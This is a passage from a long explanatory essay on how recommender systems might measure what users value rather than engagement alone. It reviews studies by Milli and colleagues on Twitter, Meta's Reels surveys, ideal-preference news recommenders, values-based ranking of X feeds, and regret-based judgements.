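| Staying for more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Quoting the tweet in one's own | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After this repair, the model also needs to know how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't, which the button doesn't measure. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people click on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, these assumptions imply that they click on 13% of those they value, and a click gets a score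 of 0.65. If users in fact valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would give a score of 0.75. The researchers call this step a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks will attract more of them for reasons other than value.

The final model captures some differences that fixed weights would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from her home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked it (0.64).

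### What the anchor decides

The choice of anchor largely determines what "value" means in this system. If the designer anchored on reports of abuse, a valued notification would be roughly one that isn't abusive. The operator of the video app could anchor on a thumbs-up given at 1 am or on the answer to a question asked the next morning, and the same mathematics would produce different rankings. The operator can't determine which anchor to use from click data, however much they collect.

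"See less often" sets a low bar for what counts as valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt begin by pointing out that a user may reply to something because it makes her angry, yet replying scores 0.93 in their results. Quoting, which people sometimes do to mock a tweet, scores 1.00, the maximum. Someone who quotes a tweet in anger and never presses the button counts as having valued it. The button can also understate value, since a user may press it on a kind of notification she likes but wants only once a week.

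The researchers judge whether the measure is valid using five kinds of evidence from a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing. For a recommender, this means checking whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what the designer means by value, whether people act for the reasons the designer assumes, whether the parts of the model relate to each other as expected, whether the measure agrees with others such as surveys, and what happens when the platform uses the measure.

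They tested only the third. They expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to raise the estimate above 0.5, and expected liking to count for more than clicking. The final model met these expectations, but they had rejected the earlier versions for not meeting them, so the result shows mainly that the model matches its designers' expectations. Comparing the scores with users' own answers would have been a harder test, which the researchers recommend but don't report doing.

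### Asking Twitter users which tweets they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, whom they recruited in February 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a website that offers small paid tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part up to four times, and 806 people gave 1,730 usable responses.

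Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for her and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts she followed. She then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet. The chronological set reflects her own decisions about whom to follow, so comparing the two sets shows the algorithm's effect.

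An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), includes the questionnaire. It begins with "How is [@author-handle] feeling in their tweet?" and "How did [@author-handle]'s tweet make you feel?" Participants answered both by rating anger, anxiety, happiness and sadness from "Not at all" to "Extremely". If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, how it made them feel about people on the Left and the Right, and whether its author was "expressing anger, frustration, or hostility" towards the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" that one when using Twitter, answering "Yes", "No" or "Indifferent".

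Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24). They also made readers angrier (0.27) and made them feel worse about their own political opponents (0.17). Readers felt slightly happier too (0.12), so the algorithm seems to have picked tweets that provoked stronger feelings of several kinds.

These standard deviations measure how much the average chronological timeline varies between users, which makes some of the effects sound larger than they are. On a scale where 0 means "not at all" and 1 means "slightly", the average anger of a tweet rose from about 0.35 to 0.55. The share of tweets expressing hostility rose from 8.5% to 11.6%.

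On the last question, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations). They preferred the chronological timeline only for political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations), and even there they said yes to the algorithm's choices far more often than no. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The audit suggests that the extra time came with very little improvement in how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw, and with political tweets they wanted less than those in the chronological timeline.

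The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey, and they rated only the top of their feeds on a few days. The audit is also evidence about a past feed, because Twitter has since become X and changed its ranking. The April 2023 system predicted ten kinds of engagement, while the "For You" model that X documented in 2026 predicts fifteen actions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is newer, but it compares X feeds with users' personal values, which are broader than whether they want to see a tweet.

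### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues next used the survey to simulate another feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, scored them 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from hostile tweets. This put a hostile tweet below others that the participant wanted equally, but still above tweets to which she was indifferent. The results for the four timelines, from the supplement to the earlier version, were:

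| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to see it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Happiness of the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

The researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to judge them, so the rise in the first row was to be expected. A real platform would have to predict the answers and would do less well. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that the algorithm had added, and readers reported feeling happier.

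But the hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated preference timeline. The stated preference timeline also contained fewer tweets from the other side. People seem to have wanted to see fewer insults to their own side and fewer tweets from their opponents, while still wanting to see their opponents insulted.

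By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, unlike some other biases reflected in engagement. If so, asking users to think harder won't remove this bias.

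### What a quick rating can show

The case for stated preferences is that they reflect more thought than clicks do. The audit's participants probably did think more than they would have while scrolling, since they answered a series of questions about each tweet and spent about half an hour on twenty tweets. But the question about wanting to see such tweets came last, just after a participant had recorded that a tweet was hostile or had made her angry. Answering the earlier questions may have helped her notice something she really minded, or it may have made "No" feel like the respectable answer.

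A rating given a few seconds after a video in an ordinary feed involves much less thought, like the thumbs-up at 1 am. Whether hindsight should have authority even when it involves more thought is a separate question. But a quick rating can distinguish the videos that held someone's attention without pleasing her from the ones she was glad to see, which watch time can't do.

Ratings of individual items can't show whether someone has watched too many of them. The woman with the video app might approve of all fourteen videos and still think the evening was a waste. A feed built from her ratings would give her better videos, but it might also keep her up later.

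### Whether an echo chamber is bad for the person in it

A feed that shows people mostly their own side can harm democracy, since voters who never hear their opponents' arguments may judge them unfairly. It can also harm the people attacked in it. But harm to the public and to other users doesn't show that the reader was wrong about what was good for her. On a hedonist view, the feed that made her happier was probably better for her.

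The objection is stronger under other accounts of welfare. If knowledge makes a life go better, a reader who loses touch with half the country's opinions loses something, even if her feed is pleasant. Her "No" may also rest on a mistake. If she has seen only her opponents' angriest tweets, she might say no to all tweets from that side even though she would enjoy a thoughtful one. Her stated preference would then differ from her informed one.

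The audit can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are, because the algorithm had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool for engagement. Milli and colleagues note that civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Until someone offers people enough of them, the result is mainly a civic objection to ranking by stated preference.

Their second version suggests that a platform can meet the civic objection without making the timeline much worse for users. It cut the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents from 33% to 17%, and the tweets it showed were ones people wanted just as much. Most participants had said yes to more tweets than the timeline could hold, so the researchers could choose among those tweets on other grounds. A platform with thousands of candidate posts would have even more to choose from.

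### Surveys at YouTube and Facebook

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back.

Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described its surveys in a blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It trains a model on these ratings to predict how viewers it didn't survey would have rated videos, and holds back some of the ratings to check the predictions. The post doesn't give the share of viewers who answer, or how much a predicted rating counts compared with a predicted hour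 of viewing.

Facebook announced in 2019 that it was asking users which friends they were closest to and which links they found worth their time. It looked for patterns in the answers, such as close friends appearing in the same photos, and used those patterns to rank posts for people it hadn't asked.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes in more detail how this works for short videos on Facebook. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. It then converts each answer to a yes or a no, which simplifies the model and removes some random variation.

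### From the people who answer to everyone else

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, so Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. Suppose it surveys 1,000 heavy users, of whom 40 answer, and 1,000 light users, of whom 10 answer. If 20 of the heavy users and 2 of the light users say that the video matched their interests, the unweighted result is 22 out of 50, or 44%. Counting each light user's answer four times lowers the result to 35%, which is what Meta would have found if both groups had answered at the same rate.

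In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, also at Meta. They estimated each user's chance of answering from her age, region, activity and time on the platform, then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the whole population on these traits. The weighting can't correct for differences that the company doesn't record. If people skip surveys because they are fed up with their feeds, respondents will still tend to be less fed up than non-respondents of the same age and activity. A survey inside the app also misses people who have stopped using it.

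Even after weighting, almost no pairing of a user and a video has a survey answer. Meta therefore trains a small additional model to estimate the probability that a given user would answer "yes" about a given video. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions about the user's behaviour, and it learns which combinations of these tend to go with a "yes". Meta uses the probabilities to raise or lower videos in the feed. It also uses them earlier, when it decides which videos to consider at all.

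For someone who never answers a survey, the system therefore still relies on behaviour, and other people's answers determine what it infers from her behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt used a similar method, but their anchor was a button rather than a survey question. If the woman watches celebrity gossip in the same way as people who are happy with it, the model will still predict that gossip suits her.

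How good are the predictions? Meta compares the new model with the rule of thumb it used before:

| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Of videos predicted to match, share that did | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Of videos that matched, share it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The new model is clearly better, but users said that more than a third of the videos it labels as matches did not match their interests. The figures also imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched users' interests, so a rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

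In a live test with over 10 million users, the new model produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. The ratings call for some caution, since a system trained to predict answers to a survey question ought to improve those answers. Meta acknowledges that it still has to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers the survey, and could better serve people with little history on the platform. Its post calls the prediction's boost to the final score "modest" but doesn't give its weight, the survey's response rate, or the point on the scale at which an answer counts as a "yes". Meta refers readers to a technical paper for the details.

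### Which question to ask

Meta has tested several questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues put three of them to separate groups of users in 18 countries, on a platform they don't name. The first asked how well the video matched the user's interests (about 59,000 answers), the second whether it was worth their time (76,000), and the third how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it (64,000). The question appeared immediately after a video, even if the user had skipped it.

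Answers about returning correlated with answers about being worth the time (0.63) and matching interests (0.58), so the three overlap but aren't interchangeable. For example, the woman might say that the fourteenth clip matched her interests a great deal and that she was very likely to come back for more, but that it was barely worth her time. Ranking by either of the first two answers would show her more clips like it, while ranking by the third would show her fewer.

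Bakhshi and colleagues favour the question about returning because it best predicts whether people use the platform the next day. This is a sensible test for a company that wants people to return, but a poor test of welfare, because people can predict that they will return without approving of it. Someone trying to give up the app could honestly answer "very likely" while wishing it weren't true.

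The same test affects which survey results the public hears about. Meta reports that retention improved every time it used its interest survey, and Bakhshi and colleagues report gains in both retention and engagement from theirs. These results show that using survey answers can help a platform's business, but not what a platform does when users say they would be better served by a feed they would use less. Milli and colleagues point out that companies paid by advertisers have a reason to resist switching to such a feed, and neither YouTube nor Meta has described a case in which it put survey answers ahead of retention.

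## Recommending what people say they ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compares a recommender built around what people would like to be choosing with one built around what they actually wanted, in an experiment with predictions registered in advance. None of the three survey questions that Meta tested asked users about these ideal preferences.

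### Two recommenders for the same reader

They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each post, participants used sliders to rate how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

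The researchers picked ten articles, partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed a lot, and trained two models for each. One predicted a reader's actual preference for the article and the other predicted her ideal preference, both from her slider settings for the remaining 42 articles. A new reader doesn't have to state her ideal preferences, because the models predict them from what she would and wouldn't read now. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. The article that a model ranked first was among the reader's own top three of the ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

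In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and each received one of the ten remaining articles. One group got an article chosen to match their actual preferences, a second got one chosen to match their ideal preferences, and a third got a random article. Both personalised recommenders beat random selection on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. For example, the recommender aiming at actual preferences was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal, and the one aiming at ideals was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

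| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

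Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are average answers on a seven-point scale. Ten of the eleven registered predictions held. The exception was that readers of the more tempting articles were no keener than other readers to read similar ones in future.

People enjoyed the ideal article less but felt better off for having read it. That gain of 0.71 points was the largest in the experiment, but the average rating was still just below the middle of the scale. The extra 35 cents a month was a hypothetical payment.

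The comparison also favored ideal preferences. When Khambatta and colleagues simulated the recommendations for their first group of participants, the ideal recommender's choices scored 15 points higher on ideal preference than the actual-preference recommender's, and only 4 points lower on actual preference. A real platform can search billions of items for something irresistible, so following users' ideals there could reduce engagement more.

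The clicks also need some interpretation, because participants could not choose to read nothing. Those who declined the recommended article were told to expect a random one of the ten, whereas on a phone they could have opened another app or gone to bed. Sixty per cent of those offered their ideal article opted for a random one instead. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the researchers would not be comparing only willing readers. They found that the main results did not depend on whether people had wanted to read it.

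But a recommender can't make people read what it recommends. Out of every 100 people, 52 would have read the tempting article and 40 the ideal one. If people who skip an article get nothing from it, the ideal article has to do each reader 1.3 times as much good to produce the same total benefit, and a seven-point scale can't measure whether it did.

The experiment also ended after one article, so it can't show whether people would still feel better off after ten ideal articles in a row or would have stopped opening the app by then. It also didn't measure whether the finance tips led anyone to save. One result suggests that people might come to like ideal articles more after reading them. Among those who had declined the recommendation, readers of ideal articles were about a quarter of a point more willing to read similar ones later. The researchers had not predicted this, and the difference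 between willing and unwilling readers was only borderline significant.

### Personal values and the "For You" feed

An operator could ask more broadly about a user's personal values rather than about articles. Epstein and colleagues used a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which range from caring, tolerance and the preservation of nature to tradition, achievement and hedonism. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, the second of which comes from accounts the user has chosen.

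Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values. But Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that the algorithm was more likely to put a post in a user's "For You" feed if it conflicted with her values than if it matched them. The researchers' own article in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, adds that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people, concern for distant strangers, dependability and nature.

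Their explanation is that people mostly like posts they agree with but often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seems to have given them far more weight than likes. Promoted posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

The study was observational, so the researchers couldn't remove replies from the ranking and see what changed. Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, whom 404 Media quotes as confirming that the algorithm once favoured replies and that angry replies brought people more angry material. He said that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, and that this had cut such material by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but the study clearly describes an older feed.

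Comparing a feed with a person's values requires deciding which values each post expresses. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from largely the same team, describes a way to do this with a language model. GPT-4o is given the post with its images and links, definitions of the 19 values and two worked examples, and it scores the post from 0 to 6 on each value. The model agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as one more person would. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had also rated, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

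The feed can then rank posts by a weighted sum:

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's score for that value)

Weights run from −1 to 1. Suppose the woman with the video app gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick family, with 5 for caring and 2 for reputation, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post about a celebrity feud, with 0 for caring and 6 for reputation, scores 0 − 3 = −3.

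This procedure assumes that two people who hold the same value will welcome the same posts. A post calling for more police and one calling for stricter gun laws might both score highly on keeping society safe, but a user who cares about safety might be furious at one of them. The scale also gives a zero to posts that attack a value, the same score as posts that don't mention it. A joke about football and a post mocking environmentalists would both score zero on preserving nature.

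A more basic assumption, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong, is that people want to see content that reflects their values. A nurse who spends all day caring for others might want slapstick in the evening. Someone who argues with a post hostile to refugees may be acting on her concern for strangers, so a post that clashes with her values can give her a chance to express them. The finding about X shows that its ranking departed from what users said they cared about. Concluding that this was bad for them also requires evidence that they didn't want the clash, such as the Twitter audit's finding that people wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed.

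Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. They showed 141 people posts from their own X feeds in two orders, the usual one and one based on a value they had rated highly. Participants correctly identified the second in 76% of trials. Everyone recognised a feed ranked by the preservation of nature, but fewer than half recognised one ranked by "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others). In a second experiment, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. They found the feeds harder to recognise as they combined more values, although the resulting feeds had almost nothing in common with the usual order. These experiments show that users can get roughly the feed they specify, but they did not test whether using that feed over time would benefit them.

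Epstein himself calls the prospect of value echo chambers "scary and dark". He suspects that many people want to see opposing views, but says he has no data on this.

### Asking while people scroll

A values survey is something people fill in once and then forget. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request whenever they like, such as a standing rule against political content after 8 pm. Their system adds the request to the ordinary ranking formula:

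score = engagement score + weight × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

A language model can estimate that satisfaction, but it would be far too slow to ask it about millions of items for every request. The researchers therefore used a language model to judge 220,000 pairs of requests and films in advance, then trained a faster model to imitate its judgements. None of these judgements came from people who had watched the films and reported being satisfied. When asked for films with a green ogre, the system ranked two *Shrek* films at the top and *Kung Fu Panda* third.

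How much a user's request affects the ranking depends on the weight it is given. In their experiments, the researchers took a weighted average of each film's place in two rankings, one by engagement and one by fit with the request. Suppose a documentary is 40th for engagement and 2nd for fit, while a thriller is 1st and 60th. If the request has 30% of the weight, the thriller averages 18.7 and the documentary 28.6, so the thriller ranks higher. At 50%, the documentary ranks higher, with 21 against 30.5. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose such weights through A/B tests, and suggest that users could choose this one. If a platform chose it by testing for engagement, users' stated wishes would count only as far as they didn't reduce engagement.

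Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, reported more control and satisfaction with this system than with traditional filters. The researchers found no fall in engagement, but with nineteen people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Typing a request still requires the user to notice that something is wrong, and people seldom stop to do that while scrolling. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts them. A user lists topics she wants to see more of or avoid, and the extension asks her about a video when it is unclear whether it fits. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to add gaming to her "avoid" list. It also shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

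The extension then uses her answers to add and remove videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour to train YouTube's own algorithm to recommend what she wants. In Shirali's model, a user has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed to train the algorithm. The extension's user avoids most of that sacrifice because the software simulates the behaviour for her.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with fifteen people. Some used a version without the prompts and had to set their preferences and start the realignment themselves.

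| | Without prompts | Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 0.14 | 11.5 |
| Videos the user wanted to see | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 21.0% | 58.7% |

The first row helps explain why settings pages fail, since people left to themselves hardly changed their preferences in ten days. The second is less surprising, because the extension was inserting videos to match those preferences. The third is encouraging. People did watch the videos they had asked for, and for slightly more than their share of the time, so at least these few users meant what they said they wanted.

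However, Compass users did not report a significantly greater sense of time well spent. With seven or eight people in each group, only a very large difference, of around one and a half standard deviations, would have had a good chance of reaching significance. Compass may therefore improve users' sense of their time somewhat, worsen it, or have no effect. The case for Compass rests on its feeds matching what people asked for, and whether such feeds lead to better evenings remains untested.

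### Whether people can tell which algorithm serves them

Another approach is to let users choose between whole recommenders and assume they will pick the one that is better for them. The July 2026 version of Schleef's experiment tests that assumption in a setting where the better recommender is known. His subjects chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. He had already measured their attitudes to risk, so he could calculate what each lottery was worth to each person.

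One algorithm ranked the lotteries by that value. The other subtracted what a lottery would cost the platform on average:

platform's score = value to the user (from 0 to 1) − expected payout ÷ 10

A cautious person might value a guaranteed $5 at 0.71 on this scale and an 80% chance of $10 at 0.80. The first algorithm puts the gamble on top. The second scores the guaranteed $5 at 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 and the gamble at 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so it puts the guaranteed $5 on top and saves the platform $3 on average.

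After ten rounds with each algorithm, subjects could pay to change their chances of getting each one for the last ten rounds. On average they were willing to pay something for the better one, but the amounts varied widely and had little relation to how much each person stood to gain. Schleef concludes that people do not reliably recognize how well a recommender serves them or judge what that is worth, and that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

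People don't find it hard to stop choosing between lotteries, so the result is more worrying for video feeds, where a user would also have to separate what was good for her from what was merely hard to stop watching. On the other hand, people use a feed for years, and twenty rounds is a short time to learn how well an algorithm serves them. The result also weakens the evidence of the 35 cents in the news experiment. If what people will pay is largely unrelated to what they gain, a higher price shows that they liked the idea of the service but is only weak evidence of how much it helped them.

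### Asking about values instead of preferences

A user's ideal preference is a ranking of items, without her reasons for it. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposes collecting those reasons as well. He starts from what people look for before they choose. For example, someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues chose it over a duller one, but she had earlier decided to make a habit of looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy and thinks it reveals more about her than the remark does.

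Some of these policies are only means to an end, such as a driver watching the road because she doesn't want to crash. A person adopts others because she thinks they are part of something good, as when she decides that being honest with her friends is part of close friendship. Only policies of the second kind are values in his sense.

He describes an interview for telling them apart. Suppose the woman with the videos says that on her lunch break she looks for things she and her sister will laugh about.

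1. The interviewer checks that she really does this. She should be able to name recent examples, including some she passed over, and say when she doesn't bother, perhaps when her sister is ill.
2. He asks why it is a good thing to do. One clear goal, such as avoiding an awkward silence on the phone, suggests a means. If she gives several loosely connected reasons and feels there are more, it is probably a value.
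3. He asks whether she would gladly stop if she could get the same benefits without it, or hand the job over to a clone. If she would rather keep doing it herself, that again suggests a value.
4. He asks where her attention goes while she does it. Someone pursuing a goal keeps checking whether it is working, and someone acting on a value tends to be absorbed in the thing itself.

If she passes, her lunchtime gossip may express a value, even though she wishes she didn't enjoy it and would rate it low as an ideal. An ideal-preference recommender would remove the gossip. Edelman's method could explain why she might miss it and what else might serve her just as well, such as a funny programme her sister also watches.

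He would then count only "meaningful choices", those guided by a person's values. In his example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job to feed her children. If she was desperate for any paying job, her choice reflects her circumstances, and an economist shouldn't conclude that she likes the job. Similarly, a recommender would discount a tap that a user made only because nothing better was on the screen.

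*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) extends the idea from individual systems to the institutions around them. It describes how a user's desire for connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market, and loses most of its meaning along the way. It proposes "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why in a structured form, so that a system could distinguish a lasting value from a fad or an addiction.

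Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting preferences for bias or missing information won't achieve this, because the corrections need a standard from outside those preferences, as Harsanyi's did. But they need an outside standard too, since they want a system to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. The clone test is good at identifying chores, but many simple pleasures pass it along with values, since people would rather eat a good dinner themselves than have a clone eat it for them. The other questions may catch some of these cases, but someone would have to check how often.

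There is little evidence so far. Edelman says that in his experience the signs of a value almost always coincide, but he gives no figures and doesn't claim that such interviews could supply enough data for a recommender. He accepts that they demand more introspection and eloquence than a click does, and that the answers are harder to verify. A shy or inarticulate person could have good values and still do badly in the interview. Four years later, Edelman and colleagues still described their approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

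### Aspirations and respectable answers

People who say they would ideally read about pensions may mean it, or they may be describing how they would like to seem. The news experiment provides some evidence for the second possibility. Choosing an article for each reader individually, instead of giving everyone the most popular one, raised actual preference by almost 7 points but ideal preference by only 3. People's ideals were apparently more alike than their tastes. This could be because the word "ideally" prompts everyone to give the same respectable answer, but it could also be because most people would benefit from advice about money.

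Yet the participants also said that they enjoyed the ideal articles less, and most turned them down, which would be odd if they were trying to impress a researcher. Platforms' own surveys also suggest that users answer candidly. According to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, platforms that asked users directly were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes towards nudity, bad language and partisan posts, which a wish to seem respectable doesn't explain.

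An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender has raised a harder version of the objection. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix showed them what they say they want and more of them cancelled, the engineer asked, would that mean their true preference was not to subscribe? The engineer found the answer unclear, and added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so it has every reason to give people what they will keep paying for.

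Cancelled subscriptions are harder for critics of engagement to explain than a shortage of clicks would be. A click may be an impulse, but people usually think at least a little before cancelling a subscription. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the patient self decides whether to use the platform at all, so temptation doesn't obviously explain why users would leave when a company recommends what they say they ideally want.

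Still, subscribers can leave a streaming service that recommends what they say they want for different reasons. One might find the documentaries dull and move to a rival with better crime shows, in which case her stated taste was a poor guide. Another might have wanted to watch less television all along. Without recommendations that keep drawing her back, she watches one good film a fortnight and cancels because that isn't worth the monthly fee, so the company loses her even though she got what she wanted. A third might leave because the system was bad at predicting which documentaries she would like, and her leaving is then no evidence about whether she wanted documentaries.

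The company could find out which of these is common. If it assigned users to the two versions at random, and 70 in every thousand cancelled with one version and 50 with the other, it could ask those who left what they now do with their evenings and whether they miss the service. But it would have to count someone who cancelled and took up running as a success, and a business that depends on subscriptions has little reason to do that.

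In reply to the engineer, one person described trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to watching for longer than intended. This person suggested that, at a minimum, users should be better off with the recommender than without it. Another person argued that what people want in the moment often differs from what they would endorse in a "less slippery" setting, and that user research could measure the difference.

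Neither reply shows that ideals should replace behaviour. A feed filled entirely with what people sincerely aspire to can still be miserable to use. Someone who wants to be a person who watches documentaries may want to watch them only some of the time. A hedonist would add that the readers in the news experiment enjoyed themselves less, and that seeing a list of unwatched documentaries every day could make users feel guilty.

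This problem arises partly because asking someone how much she would ideally like to read an article invites her to judge it on its own, without having to fill an evening or give up anything else. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people set how often particular kinds of content appear, for instance more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip. If the woman had to divide up a week's viewing, she might ask for two documentaries, gossip at lunch and nothing after 11 on a work night. That answer is less flattering than "documentaries", but it would be more useful to an operator.

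## Regret, time well spent and other judgements made afterwards

A weekly viewing plan is only a forecast. The woman who asks for two documentaries hasn't watched them yet, and by Sunday she may have found one of them dull and the gossip at lunch the best part of her week. If the operator asks her afterwards, she knows what the videos were like and how they affected her Friday, and she isn't being tempted by the next video, as she was at 11 pm. That brings her closer to the informed self whom Harsanyi wanted to consult, and the operator can survey her, which it couldn't do with a hypothetical self.

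Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, propose that an operator show a user a summary of the past month's recommendations and of how she used the system, give her time to think about it, and then ask her to rate how happy she is with it or how well it matches her goals. They argue that informed, deliberate and perhaps retrospective judgements are better than immediate ones, and report that some technology companies already use a version of this idea, sometimes called "the regret test". The slogan "time well spent", which the former Google designer Tristan Harris popularised, refers to the same kind of judgement.

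A monthly summary can show how the videos add up, which a rating of a single video can't. If the woman spends two hours on the app on twenty evenings, the summary will show a total of forty hours. But to judge that month, she needs to compare it with one in which she spent those hours differently. She hasn't experienced that other month, and the summary can't show what she would have done in it.

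### Television and life satisfaction

Stray and colleagues say that many people watch more television than they endorse in retrospect, citing *Does watching TV make us happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2006). The three economists suspected that people watch too much because television gives pleasure at the push of a button, while harms such as lost sleep and neglected friends come later. They used a survey in which 42,021 people in 22 European countries rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and said how long they watched on an average weekday.

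People who watched for more than two and a half hours a day scored 0.18 points lower than those who watched for less than half an hour, after allowing for income, age, marital status, employment and other differences. Among workers who largely set their own hours, and could have used the time for paid work, those who watched for half an hour or more scored 0.33 to 0.38 points lower than those who watched less. Among workers with little control over their hours, the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

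The survey had no question about regret over watching television, so it doesn't directly support Stray and colleagues' claim. *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2005), an earlier version of the study, says in its abstract that people with valuable time regret their viewing, but its evidence was also lower life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a judgement about a whole life, and many things besides television affect it.

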